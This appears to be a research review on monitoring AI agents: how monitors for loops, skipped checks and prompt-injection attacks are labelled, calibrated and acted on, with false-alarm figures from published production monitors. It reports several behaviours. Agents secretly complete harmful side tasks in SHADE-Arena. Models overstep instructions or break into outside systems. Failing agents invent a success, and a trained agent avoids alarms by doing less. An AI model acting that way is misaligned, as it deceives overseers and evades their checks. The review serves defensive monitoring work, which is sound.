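An old run may have a label for only one question, such as whether an attack succeeded. Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) show in *Write Once, Check Many* how to add labels for other questions without collecting new data. They took 300 stored runs from each of τ-bench, τ²-bench and SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which some agents secretly complete a harmful side task. They then wrote new policies and used scripts to determine which runs broke them.

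One policy forbids emailing any address that does not appear in the user's messages. The script collects the addresses from those messages and compares them with the recipients of every email the agent successfully sent. For the four SHADE-Arena policies that combine several facts like this, two independently written scripts agreed on every label. The team also inspected three violations and three non-violations for each SHADE-Arena policy and found no errors.

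The same method could label skipped checks in coding runs. A script could mark every submission in the Graphectory trajectories that had no passing test since the last edit. This would provide thousands of labels with almost no manual work, and each would identify the exact step. The labels would not be a fair test of a monitor that applies the same rule, because the monitor and the script would always agree, even where the rule is wrong. They are better suited to testing statistical monitors and language models, which detect skipped checks in a different way.

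Agents may also break rules more often in such a test set than in daily use, which inflates a monitor's precision. In the team's main policy sets, agents broke each rule in 10% to 65% of the runs it applied to, partly because the researchers dropped two SHADE-Arena policies with fewer violations.

Some questions, such as whether an agent shared private information, are too vague for a script to answer. A language model can answer them, but rereading long trajectories for every new policy takes a lot of compute. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore had a model read each trajectory once, before it had seen any policy, and write a ledger, a factual account of the agent's actions. A second model later used only the ledger to check whether the agent had complied with each policy.

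On all eight policy sets, a 12-billion-parameter model was at least as accurate reading the best type of ledger as reading the full trajectory, and on four it was significantly more accurate. On SHADE-Arena policies that combine several facts, the AUROC was 0.777 with the ledger and 0.706 with the full trajectory. Checking eight policies with the ledger used about a fifth of the tokens that rereading the full trajectory did. Checking a single policy used slightly more, because writing the ledger also takes tokens.

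The ledger's main weakness is that any fact it omits is missing from every later check. Ledgers did worse than full trajectories on computer-use runs (0.770 against 0.896), where much of the evidence was in long file contents and command outputs. They also did worse on policies about message content. Test output is the same kind of evidence, so a ledger might well omit the line that shows a test never ran.

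Loops are particularly easy to lose in a ledger, because a summary that merges repeated actions can remove the repetition a loop detector needs. In one example, a ledger with fixed sections reduced ten purchases to a single line. Even with a more detailed ledger, an AUROC of 0.777 is too low to treat the reader's verdicts as true labels. It would be more sensible to use the verdicts to select runs for people to label, with access to the original trajectories.

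### How reliable are labels from language models?

MAST has the best-documented labelling process. Cemri and colleagues had three experts label five runs per round, discussing disagreements and revising the definitions after each round. In the final rounds, the experts' agreement reached a kappa of 0.88. OpenAI's o1 then labelled the full collection. Its agreement with the experts was a kappa of 0.77 with worked examples and 0.58 without them.

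The labeler's accuracy was 94%, but that overstates its reliability, because most of the 14 failure modes are absent from most runs and answering "absent" is usually correct. Its recall was 77% and its precision 83%. These errors lower the score of even a perfect monitor. Suppose 100 runs contain a failure, and a perfect monitor flags only those 100. With the same recall and precision, the labels would mark 77 of them and about 15 runs without the failure. Measured against the labels, the perfect monitor would have a precision of 77% and a recall of 77/92, or about 84%. A difference of a few points between two good monitors on such data therefore means little.

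The experts' kappa of 0.88 may also be hard to reproduce, because they had refined the definitions together. In *Repair or Resample?*, three trained annotators gave each failure a main category, choosing from four categories derived from MAST, and their kappa was 0.62.

Locating a failure is harder than naming it. The same annotators all chose the same step as the earliest at which something could have been done in 74% of cases, and at least two agreed in 96%. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), another collection of failed multi-agent runs, initial agreement measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa, was 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the decisive step. Its annotators settled every disagreement by discussion, so the published labels look more certain than the first judgements were.

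Language models have done much worse at this. Dubey cites results from 2025 in which automated methods found the responsible agent in 53.5% of failed runs and the exact step in 14.2%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 54% on the steps in AFTraj-2K, which suggests a large improvement, though the datasets differ. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that models could sometimes recognise broad categories of error in debates between agents, but struggled to trace an error to a particular turn or to judge whether a later reply had repaired it. In *MAESTRO* (2026), models given the same information and definitions attributed the same failures to different causes.

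Stronger models and a structured procedure give better labels. Huang and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro inspect every step of the *MASIF* runs, and two people then reviewed 73 of its labels. Both reviewers kept 64 of them (88%), and they jointly rejected none. They also found 21 errors that Gemini had missed, but agreed on only five of these. When three other models labelled 90 of the runs, 174 errors were identified by at least three of the four models. Gemini had found 157 of these, which made up 69% of its labels; the rest were matched by at most one other model.

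Many of the disputed cases involved evidence from distant steps or repeated signs of one underlying error. Both are common in loops, where annotators must decide whether ten failed attempts are ten errors or one. A loop-detection dataset should document that choice, because it changes the number of failures and the step at which each begins.

Even perfect annotators could disagree about the decisive step, because a failed run may have had several chances of recovery. Huang and colleagues restored failed runs to a point just before an implicit failure and continued them with that step either unchanged or corrected. In one set of MetaGPT runs, the correction raised the success rate from 1% to 47%, although these errors had been labelled as non-decisive on their own. In one set of maths problems, 42% of the failed runs succeeded even with the step unchanged, because the agents made different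 choices afterwards.

The corrections had a clear effect in four of seven settings. Gemini wrote them and may have supplied part of the solution as well as removing the error. Still, a monitor that flags one of these steps has arguably found a point where the run could have been saved, and a benchmark that accepts only one exact step would count that alarm as wrong. A fairer benchmark would accept any of several plausible steps, or report how far each alarm was from the labelled step.

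## How often do these monitors raise false alarms?

The hybrid loop detector of George and colleagues caught 86% of bad runs and flagged only about 2% of healthy ones. Still, about 30 of its 79 alarms (38%) were false, because healthy runs outnumbered bad ones 27 to 1.

Precision falls further when failures are rarer. The table applies the same recall and false-alarm rate to 100,000 runs.

| Share of runs with a bad cycle | Bad cycles found | False alarms | Precision |
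|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6% (as in the IBM data) | 3,096 | 1,928 | 62% |
| 1% | 860 | 1,980 | 30% |
| 0.1% | 86 | 1,998 | 4% |

At a base rate of 0.1%, about 96% of alarms are false. For half of them to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.086%, or about one false alarm per 1,160 healthy runs, with no loss of recall. At that rate, the 1,518 healthy runs in the IBM data would produce only one or two false alarms, too few to confirm that rate with much confidence.

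Serious loops seem to be rare in today's strongest models, and coding agents that have a test suite nearly always run it. A monitor for loops or skipped checks would therefore probably examine mostly healthy runs.

### From single steps to whole runs

Many monitors judge every step, so a long run gives them many chances to raise a false alarm. If the chance is p at each step and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n steps is

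1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a monitor has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm at each check, and the errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of raising at least one over a run of 100 checks. To keep the chance for the whole run at 5%, the false alarm rate per check would have to be about 0.05%.

False alarms tend to cluster in a few runs because the steps in a real run aren't independent. An unusual task or a tool with odd output can make many steps look suspicious, and a method such as CUSUM carries part of its score from one step to the next. Suppose a tenth of healthy runs trigger an alarm at 10% of their steps, and the rest never do. The false alarm rate then averages 1% per step, but only about 10% of 100-step runs contain a false alarm.

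Flags can cluster only weakly within episodes. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, on agents that may leak information. The threshold was meant to flag 5% of calls. If flags were independent, about 69% of episodes would contain at least one. The actual share was 59%, still far too high for a monitor that stops the agent at every flag.

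The researchers then chose a stricter threshold that would halt at most 5% of the episodes in which the agent refused to leak. It flagged only 0.1% of the calls in those episodes, but it also caught only 26% of the leaking episodes by the time of the first leak, far fewer than the looser threshold did. So "5% false alarms" can describe two very different monitors, depending on whether the percentage is of calls or of whole episodes.

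### Rules that also flag ordinary work

Temporal rules always give the same result on the same log, but they can still raise many false alarms. Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded runs through five rules, each requiring approval before a certain kind of action: destroying data, disabling a protection, moving money, sending information out, or changing a device or setting.

On GPT-4o's AgentDojo runs, the rules flagged 36 of the 123 runs without an attack, a false-alarm rate of 29.3%. The 95% confidence interval is wide (22.0% to 37.8%) because there are so few of these runs. The rules also flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%). Both rates vary widely between kinds of task.

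| Tasks | Successful attacks flagged | Healthy runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% (19 of 24) |
| Slack | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |

Detection and false alarm rates are both highest in banking and lowest in travel. AgentDojo's logs contain no approvals, so the rules flag every action of a risky type. In banking, they flag transfers an attacker wants as well as legitimate ones, such as a bill the user asked the agent to pay. Travel tasks rarely involve payments or outgoing messages, so the rules flag few attacks and few legitimate actions.

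When Kekatos and colleagues replaced their keyword-based labels for 54 tools with better ones assigned by a person, detection rose to 79.9%, but the false-alarm rate also rose, to 43.9%, because the rules now covered more of the tools that both attackers and ordinary users need.

Adding rules also raises the false alarm rate. Individually, the five rules flagged between 0% and 13% of the healthy runs. Together they flagged 29.3%, because a run is flagged if any one rule raises an alarm. A developer who adds ten reasonable rules to a coding agent may therefore get frequent false alarms even if each rule rarely raises one.

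The rules also flagged 347 of STAC's 483 attack chains (71.8%), but STAC has no healthy runs, so this result can't show whether the rules distinguish attacks from normal work. The rules flagged 23.6% of R-Judge's unsafe records and 16.3% of its safe ones, a small difference. Many of the unsafe records involve what the agent wrote, such as bad advice, which rules about types of action can't detect.

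A simple way to compare such results is the likelihood ratio, which is recall divided by the false-alarm rate. An alarm multiplies the odds that a run is bad by this ratio:

odds after an alarm = likelihood ratio × odds before it.

The IBM loop detector is about 43 times as likely to flag a run that contains a loop as one that doesn't. The equivalent ratio for the five rules is 2.4 on AgentDojo and 1.4 on R-Judge. If attackers targeted 1% of runs and always succeeded, only about 2% of the rules' alarms on AgentDojo would be for real attacks.

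### Tying a rule to specific data

Two banking runs can use the same tools in the same order, so that only the account numbers distinguish a legitimate payment from an attack. Suppose that in both runs the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the first, the inbox contains a supplier's invoice, and the agent pays an account that appears in the transaction history. In the second, an attacker's email asks the agent to "pay the March difference", and the agent pays an account that appears only in that email.

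Kekatos and colleagues therefore replaced the rule about moving money with one that uses a variable for the payee:

∀p G(transfer(p) → P known(p)).

The agent may pay a payee only if that payee already appeared as a sender or recipient in the account data. With this condition, the payment rule raised false alarms on 6 of GPT-4o's 25 healthy banking runs (24%), down from 11 (44%). Detection fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. A comparable rule for emails, which flags only recipients missing from the user's contacts, reduced false alarms from 15.2% to 10.9% and detection from 42.5% to 39.2%.

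Both changes improved the likelihood ratio, which rose from 1.8 to 2.9 for payments and from 2.8 to 3.6 for emails. The payments result could be luck, since it rests on only 25 healthy banking runs. But across 700 healthy banking runs pooled from many models, the payee rule removed 75 false alarms. It couldn't add any, because it flags only cases that the old rule also flagged.

The overall benefit was smaller, because a healthy run that no longer breaks the payment rule may still break another. With all five rules active, the two refinements together lowered the false-alarm rate from 29.0% to 24.2% in the pooled runs from all four kinds of task, while detection hardly changed. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the general rules are suitable for choosing runs for people to review, but not for blocking actions.

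### Setting a threshold on healthy runs

Someone has to choose the score at which a statistical monitor raises an alarm. Raising this threshold reduces false alarms, but it helps only if bad runs score higher than healthy ones. They don't under the simplest of George and colleagues' methods, which counts calls between components and sets the threshold at the average count plus m standard deviations.

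| m | Bad cycles found | Healthy runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 98% | 78% |
| 1.4 | 44% | 35% |
| 1.5 | 37% | 24% |
| 1.8 | 14% | 16% |

At m = 1.8, the method flagged a slightly larger share of healthy runs than of bad ones, and no threshold could have made it a good loop detector.

With a better score, a developer can set the threshold without any examples of failure. Dubey does this using the highest score from each healthy run. Because each run contributes one score, a 5% false-alarm target applies to the whole run, so the false-alarm rate doesn't add up over many steps.

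The number of healthy runs limits how low the false-alarm rate can go. Suppose the developer uses the highest score among n healthy runs as the threshold. If the next healthy run is of the same kind, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 runs, so the chance that it comes first and triggers a false alarm is

1 / (n + 1).

Dubey treats 15 healthy runs as the minimum for a baseline. With 15 runs, the false-alarm rate would average 6.3% even at the highest threshold, and one developer in twenty would, by chance, get a rate above 18%. Lowering the average to 0.1% would take 999 healthy runs.

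The calculation also assumes that future runs resemble the recorded ones. Longer tasks cause more false alarms because the score has more time to climb. The healthy runs must be separate from those used to train the monitor, because a monitor predicts its training data unusually well and the threshold would end up too low. If some of the "healthy" runs contain unnoticed failures, the threshold may be too high, and the monitor will miss similar failures later.

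### When the agent changes

Dubey tested how much the resemblance matters by training and calibrating the monitor on runs by Qwen2.5 7B, then using it on runs by Llama 3.1 8B with the same tasks, tools and planted failures. The monitor raised false alarms on 75% of the healthy Llama runs, and its AUROC was 0.527, barely better than chance. When Dubey recalibrated it on healthy Llama runs, the AUROC rose to 0.885.

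The monitor therefore raised false alarms because it had learned what was normal for Qwen and flagged Llama's ordinary behaviour as a fault, not because the Llama runs were especially hard to judge. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms but couldn't have fixed the ranking. Healthy and failed runs had similar scores, so the monitor needed a new baseline to tell them apart.

When Dubey ran agents at a temperature of 0.9, the monitor flagged 36% of healthy runs, even with a new baseline from runs at that temperature. Healthy behaviour probably varies so much at 0.9 that a small baseline sample doesn't cover it. In a separate comparison at 0.9, the monitor flagged 6 of 38 healthy runs (16%), so the false alarm rate also varies between sets of tasks.

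Dubey concludes that the healthy runs have to match the deployment in temperature, tools and response times, as well as in the model. Retraining the monitor is quick, so most of the work is collecting and checking new healthy runs. This could be a considerable burden for developers who change a coding agent's model or tools every few weeks. If they skip it, the false-alarm rate measured before the change may no longer apply.

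### Fixed checks compared with the statistical monitor

A monitor can detect some failures without a threshold or a learned baseline of normal behavior. Dubey wrote two such checks. One recomputes the total in the agent's answer from the results its tools returned, and the other confirms that the agent made every call the task required. Dubey then compared them with the statistical monitor on the same runs.

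| | Fixed checks | Statistical monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caught at temperature 0.2 | 60% with totals alone, 96% with both checks | 54% |
| False alarms at temperature 0.2 | 0 of 63 | 11 of 63 (17%) |
| Failures caught at temperature 0.9 | 65% with totals alone, 96% with both checks | 40% |
| False alarms at temperature 0.9 | 0 of 38 | 6 of 38 (16%) |

Dubey wrote the checks after studying failures in the runs at 0.2, so those runs were not a fair test. On 120 new runs, the unchanged checks caught 93% of the failures and raised no false alarms on 64 healthy runs. Without adjustment, they also caught all 110 failures on Llama 3.1 8B, though that set had only 10 healthy runs. Changing the model affects these checks much less than it affects the statistical monitor, because a sum is right or wrong whichever model wrote it.

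Zero false alarms in 63 runs doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. If the true rate is f, the chance of seeing none in 63 runs is

(1 − f)⁶³,

which drops to 5% when f is 4.6%. With 95% confidence, then, the true rate is below 4.6%, but it could well be 2% or 3%. At a base rate of 0.1%, a false-alarm rate of 4.6% would give even these checks a precision of only about 2%.

The evidence is much stronger for another of Dubey's checks, which tests whether each tool result has a format that the tool can produce. It raised no false alarms on 1,825 healthy runs, so its false-alarm rate is probably below 0.16%. But it caught only 44% of the planted loops and 46% of the planted corruptions of tool results, and it caught no other type of failure.

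The tasks also suited the checks unusually well. The agents worked with simulated tools on problems whose answer included a total, and Dubey knew in advance which calls each task required. In coding work, a bug report rarely lists the steps needed to fix the bug, and a patch has no total to recompute. Coding agents allow a few equally mechanical checks, such as whether the submitted files match the version that passed the tests. These could have a similarly low false-alarm rate, but Dubey's results don't show that they do.

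A fixed check can still raise false alarms. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) examines programs that language models wrote for games and for managing online services. Some of these programs contain checks meant to detect when the program has stopped working. Among 18 programs that adjust a service's capacity, five had a check that raised an alarm in 30% to 90% of episodes in which nothing had changed.

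In the video game Seaquest, the checks built into programs that Codex wrote caught 48% of failures and raised alarms in 21% of unchanged episodes. When asked for a separate monitor, Codex wrote one that caught 75% of failures and raised alarms in only 1% of unchanged episodes. Dubey's checks therefore probably work well more because of the exact facts they compare than because they have no threshold.

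### Rates from monitors in use

The figures companies have published for monitors in daily use cover dangerous actions rather than loops or skipped checks, but they still give an idea of how often a monitor interrupts real work.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reviews a coding agent's riskier actions before they run. A fast first stage, which errs on the side of blocking, flagged 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls by employees. A second stage reasons more carefully about the flagged actions, which lowered the false-alarm rate to 0.4%. But the full system missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, compared with 6.6% for the first stage alone.

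If a session contained 100 such calls and the false alarms were independent, a rate of 0.4% would produce at least one false alarm in 33% of sessions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, contained a blocked action. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because sessions vary in length and many routine actions never reach the classifier. The 10% also includes both correct and mistaken blocks, so it doesn't show how many were justified, though Anthropic regards it as evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing legitimate tasks.

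Precision also depends on how common dangerous calls are. If one call in 1,000 were dangerous, a classifier with a 0.4% false-alarm rate and 83% recall would have a precision of about 17%. Anthropic doesn't publish the real share of dangerous calls, so the classifier's precision in use is unknown.

OpenAI has a similar system for its Codex agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a restricted environment and needed no review. A separate agent reviewed the other 720 and denied 7, which is about 1% of the reviewed actions and 0.07% of all actions. Either figure could be reported as "the denial rate".

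The snapshot doesn't separate correct denials from false ones. In a related test on requests that users had approved, OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1%. Some of the remaining 0.9% may have been correct denials, because users don't always judge correctly. In an experiment by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command, and 86% of them approved it.

A broad first stage can create a lot of review work. After its models had broken into outside systems during security tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million past transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. The first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%. In the second stage, Claude read the flagged transcripts and found the four incidents that the company already knew about. The first-stage flags weren't necessarily all false alarms, since many of those transcripts may really have contained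 web addresses. But Claude had to read 2.3 million transcripts per incident, too many for any team of people to read.

Only Anthropic and OpenAI are known to have published anything about monitors that review their internal agents' actions afterwards, according to *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* by GovAI, an AI governance research institute. Outsiders can't judge how well those monitors work from what the companies have published. The five things GovAI recommends that companies report or improve include how many test attacks reach a human reviewer, but not a false-alarm rate.

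OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that reads an agent's whole trajectory, which makes it closer to the monitors for loops and skipped checks. The first version was deliberately cautious. OpenAI has since adjusted it to interrupt less often but gives no rate for either version. For its automatic code reviewer, OpenAI accepted somewhat lower recall in return for higher precision, because people bypass a safeguard that is slow or noisy.

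## What should happen when a monitor raises an alarm?

A false alarm does almost no harm if the monitor only writes a line to a log, but it can make the whole task fail if the monitor ends the run. A detector that is accurate enough for logging may therefore raise far too many false alarms to be used for ending runs.

| Response | What happens | Harm to a healthy run | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
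| Log | The monitor records the alarm for later | None | A failing run carries on |
| Warn | The agent gets a message and continues | The agent may abandon a sound approach | The agent can ignore the message |
| Block | The proposed call doesn't run | A lost step, or a failed task if the call was essential | The agent may propose the same call again |
| Roll back | The run returns to an earlier state | Good work since that point disappears | Nothing can unsend an email |
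| End the run | The agent stops | The task fails | Work may stop halfway |
| Call a person | The run waits for a decision | Delay | People get tired of alarms, or approve too readily |

*AgentLTL* warns that stopping an agent can itself do damage. For example, an agent that stops after charging a customer but before placing the order leaves the customer charged for nothing. Letting a hopeless run continue is also harmful. Zhao and colleagues advise agents to cap the effort they spend on repairs, because agents that can no longer recover often invent a success instead of reporting failure.

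### When a response does more harm than good

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, compare the runs that a response rescues with those it ruins. Suppose a share p of runs would fail if nobody intervened. If the response rescues a share r of these, and ruins a share d of the runs that would have succeeded, the success rate changes by

Δ = p·r − (1 − p)·d.

Responding to alarms helps only if p > d / (r + d), where p is the share of runs that would fail without a response, r is the share of those runs that the response rescues, and d is the share of the other runs that it ruins. If 30% of runs would fail and the response rescues 12% of them, it does net harm once it ruins more than about 5% of the others. A monitor that flags 10% of healthy runs reaches that point if the response ruins half of the healthy runs it flags. If the monitor only logs its alarms, it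 ruins no runs and d is zero.

The team trained a small language model to predict failure while an agent was working. It did well on new tasks, with an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted a failure, the software either undid the agent's latest action and let the agent try again, or added a message that failure was likely.

On HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, these responses cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to between 35% and 39%. GLM-4.7's success rate fell by at most 4 points. No version of the response raised any of the three models' success rates on HotPotQA or on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks.

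The responses helped only in ALFWorld, a simulated household where the agents nearly always failed. In a pilot with Qwen3-8B, 89% of runs failed. The response rescued about 12% of those runs and ruined about 56% of the ones that would have succeeded. This puts the break-even failure rate at 82%, and the formula gives a gain of about 4.5 percentage points. In the full test of 202 tasks, the clearest gain was 2.8 points. Most agents in daily use succeed much more often, so interruptions could ruin more of their runs.

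### Telling the agent what is wrong

The message in that experiment said that failure was likely but not why. Dubey tested how much detail an agent needs, using 55 runs with wrong answers that fixed checks had flagged. The software returned each run to the agent's last fact-gathering step, and the agent continued from there. Dubey repeated every version of the test three times.

| What the agent received | Wrong runs recovered |
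|---|---|
| Another attempt, with no message | 16% |
| The name of the check that failed | 45% |
| A general request to check its work | 36% |
| The finding, with the values | 36% |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% |

Since 16% of the runs recovered on a plain retry, only the recoveries above that rate are due to the message. Dubey compared five kinds of help with the plain retry. Only telling the agent where to look, which led to recovery in 45% of runs, had an effect that remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. Supplying the values led to recovery in 36%, although 26 of the 55 messages contained the correct total. The agents apparently gained more from knowing where to look than from seeing the answer, though the difference could be due to chance.

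Across all 120 runs in the trial, telling the agent which check had failed raised the success rate from 52% to 73% and added about one model call per run. The checks didn't flag any correct runs, so this feedback harmed none of them, but the trial doesn't show what happens when an agent is told that a correct answer is wrong.

Liu, Chen and colleagues ran SWE-agent with a live monitor on the 86 bug-fixing tasks where its loops or plan violations had persisted in most reruns. If the agent repeated a cycle or skipped a phase, the monitoring software deleted the latest step from the agent's history and sent it a message. For a cycle, the message included an instruction to "summarize the failing behavior and choose one decisive next step". If the agent only stayed in one phase too long, the software kept the step and added advice.

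| Model | Tasks | Solved, without → with monitor | Average steps | Runs with cycles | Runs that broke the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17 | 11.8% → 35.3% | 38.1 → 26.6 | 100% → 5.9% | 52.9% → 17.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 | 8.7% → 21.7% | 41.4 → 28.3 | 100% → 0% | 73.9% → 17.4% |
| Devstral-Small | 46 | 10.9% → 17.8% | 99.5 → 39.6 | 100% → 8.9% | 37.0% → 8.9% |

The paper's abstract gives the improvement as 6.9 to 23.5 percentage points across the three models, and its introduction gives an average of 11.9 points when the same data are pooled across all tasks. In total, the agents solved 9 bugs without the monitor and 19 with it. The introduction also reports that 94.1% of the monitored runs were free of problems, but that figure counts only cycles, and about 13% of the runs still broke the plan.

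The true gain is probably smaller than ten bugs, because the two conditions had different standards for counting a bug as solved. Without the monitor, the agent had to solve the bug in every rerun that showed the problem, whereas with the monitor one successful run was apparently enough. An agent with a 30% chance of solving a bug on each attempt would solve it twice in a row only 9% of the time, so a useless monitor could appear to raise its success rate from 9% to 30%. The trial also had no plain-retry condition like Dubey's, and no healthy runs that a false alarm could have harmed.

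*Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at Meta that did include healthy runs. A language model reads a coding agent's trajectory at regular intervals while the agent keeps working. If it detects a loop, repeated tool errors or a departure from the user's instructions, it gives the agent a reminder that the user doesn't see. The system ran on half of the company's live traffic for 15 days. Sessions in that half had significantly fewer failed tool calls, tokens and interventions by engineers than sessions in the other half. Because the comparison covers whole groups of users rather than only the flagged runs, the results include any harm from false alarms. They don't show whether the code was better.

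The team's best-known figure is weaker evidence. A language model classified 91% of the 5,194 runs that received a single warning as recovered, based on the 15 steps after the warning. A run that doesn't recover is likely to get a second warning, which removes it from this group. Some of the agents would also have recovered without the warning. When people reviewed a few dozen of the runs marked as recovered, they found that about one in seven had not recovered.

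### Refusing calls and ending runs

A monitor can warn the agent and let it decide what to do, or it can block the call. *AgentLTL* compares two ways of enforcing the same temporal rules on its arithmetic tasks. In the "block-and-warn" setting, the software refuses a call that breaks a rule and explains why, but allows the call if the agent immediately repeats it unchanged. The "soft-block" setting also refuses the call, but ends the run after three violations of the same rule. Each model did 360 runs in each setting.

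| Model | Compliance: no enforcement / block and warn / forced end | Correct answers: no enforcement / block and warn / forced end |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 / 0.717 / 0.623 | 32.5% / 30.0% / 27.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 / 0.961 / 0.877 | 50.8% / 91.1% / 50.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 / 0.829 / 0.799 | 43.3% / 40.3% / 41.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 / 0.867 / 0.530 | 55.6% / 78.6% / 32.5% |
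| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 / 0.896 / 0.937 | 98.9% / 84.2% / 91.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 / 0.823 / 0.739 | 94.4% / 71.1% / 64.4% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 / 0.891 / 0.724 | 82.8% / 76.7% / 59.7% |

Blocking with a warning improved compliance for five of the seven models, but it lowered the share of correct answers for five. The average share still rose by about 2 points, entirely because of large gains for Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Forced termination lowered the share of correct answers for every model, by 13 points on average, because it gave the agents no chance to recover. The researchers write that forced termination was the worst setting for compliance in four of the seven models, but their figures show three.

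Acting on a correct alarm can do harm. DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually got the right answer even though it made calls in the wrong order. Blocking improved the order but lowered the model's accuracy by 23 points, which is justified only if the order itself matters.

Agents could repeat a blocked call, which should protect them from a mistaken rule, but they did so after only 2.4% of about 135,000 enforcement events. Agents that give way this easily would probably also give way to a false alarm.

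Chen and colleagues tried several responses to loops in one agent, Qwen3-8B with a summarised history. The table also includes training, which changes the agent instead of responding to its loops.

| Response | Runs with a loop | Tasks solved | Steps per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.00 | 23,900 |
| Refuse the repeated call | 5.7% | 25.3% | 14.71 | 24,900 |
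| Remind the agent | 58.7% | 23.7% | 14.85 | 23,200 |
| Ask the agent to criticise itself | 55.3% | 24.3% | 14.62 | 24,100 |
| End the run | 57.3% | 21.7% | 13.08 | 21,600 |
| Train on past loops | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.67 | 12,700 |

The 5.7% for refused calls counts only calls that ran. In 71.3% of tasks, the agent still proposed a call it had already made, compared with 69.8% when nothing stopped it. The software returned the earlier result with a warning, and the agent carried on much as before. Blocking didn't save tokens, because the model still had to write out every refused call in full. Blocking would be more useful where repeating the call is slow, expensive or harmful, such as making a second payment.

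Ending the run saved some steps but didn't turn any failing run into a success. The drop in solved tasks could be chance, because each of these responses was tested in only one run on 300 tasks. Ending a run makes most sense when another attempt can't succeed. In a small live test by Dubey, a broken tool gave agents the same faulty result on every retry. The monitor stopped all five looping runs at step 10, whereas they had previously continued to step 30.

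### Why the trials disagree

In most of these trials, the response changed the behaviour the monitor measured much more than it changed the agent's success rate. SWE-agent's cycles almost disappeared, but it still failed to solve nearly four in five bugs. Qwen3-8B executed far fewer repeated calls but solved the same share of tasks. A fall in alarms is therefore poor evidence that a response works, and researchers need to measure success separately.

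The trials conflict most clearly on reminders, which nearly eliminated cycles in SWE-agent but did not reduce the loop rate of Qwen3-8B. Part of the conflict comes from how Chen and colleagues measured loops in the Qwen3-8B trial. They count a run as looping after one repeat, so a later reminder can't change the label. But reminders also hardly changed the number of steps or solved tasks in that trial. In the SWE-agent trial, Liu, Chen and colleagues used larger models in most of their runs, and their software deleted the failed step instead of leaving it in the history for the agent to imitate. Either difference might explain the better result, but neither team tested them separately.

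Warnings helped at Meta but did harm in the experiments by Vasudev and colleagues. Meta's warnings identified the problem and suggested what to do, while those in the experiments only predicted failure. The two teams also measured different things, which matters because an agent that gives up early on a hard question uses fewer tokens but gets the answer wrong.

The response should therefore depend on how precise the alarm is and how much harm a mistake would do. A statistical monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate is suitable for logging or perhaps a gentle reminder. A fixed check that almost never raises a false alarm can justify a rollback. In the February example, the software could reject the submission and return a message that no test had passed since the agent's last edit. If the agent had only corrected a comment, the alarm would be false and the agent would lose the time of one test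 run.

### Training the agent on its own alarms

Alarms can also serve as training data. Chen and colleagues collected 8,000 pairs of actions from Qwen3-8B's own runs. In each pair, the rejected action y⁻ is a repeated call that returned nothing new, and the preferred action y⁺ is the first different, non-repeating action that the agent took later in the same run. Direct preference optimisation, a standard training method, then minimises

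L = −log σ(β [log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))]).

Here x is the history before the repeat, π and π₀ are the probabilities under the trained and original models, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the trained model stays to the original. Minimising L makes the preferred action more likely relative to the repeat.

The method doesn't require human labels or knowledge of whether a run succeeded, and 83% of the pairs came from failed runs. Training reduced the share of tasks in which the agent proposed repeating an earlier call from 69.8% to 13.6%, whereas blocking had not reduced it.

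An obvious objection is that such training teaches an agent to avoid alarms rather than do the work. An agent can avoid every loop by giving up after one step. Chen and colleagues make this precise. Suppose each action after the history has been summarised has at least a probability δ of being a repeat, because the agent can't tell old actions from new ones. If the agent makes at most ε repeats per task on average, then its average number of such actions W satisfies

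W ≤ ε / δ.

Unless the agent gets better at recognising repeats, it can reduce them only by doing less.

Some results fit this worry. With a higher learning rate, the loop rate fell to 0.7%, but the agent took only 1.6 steps per task and solved 19.3% of tasks instead of 25.1%. Even with the standard settings, at 250 points where the original agent had looped, the trained agent ended the task 24.0% of the time, up from 3.6%. It was no more likely to choose the action that had originally broken the loop.

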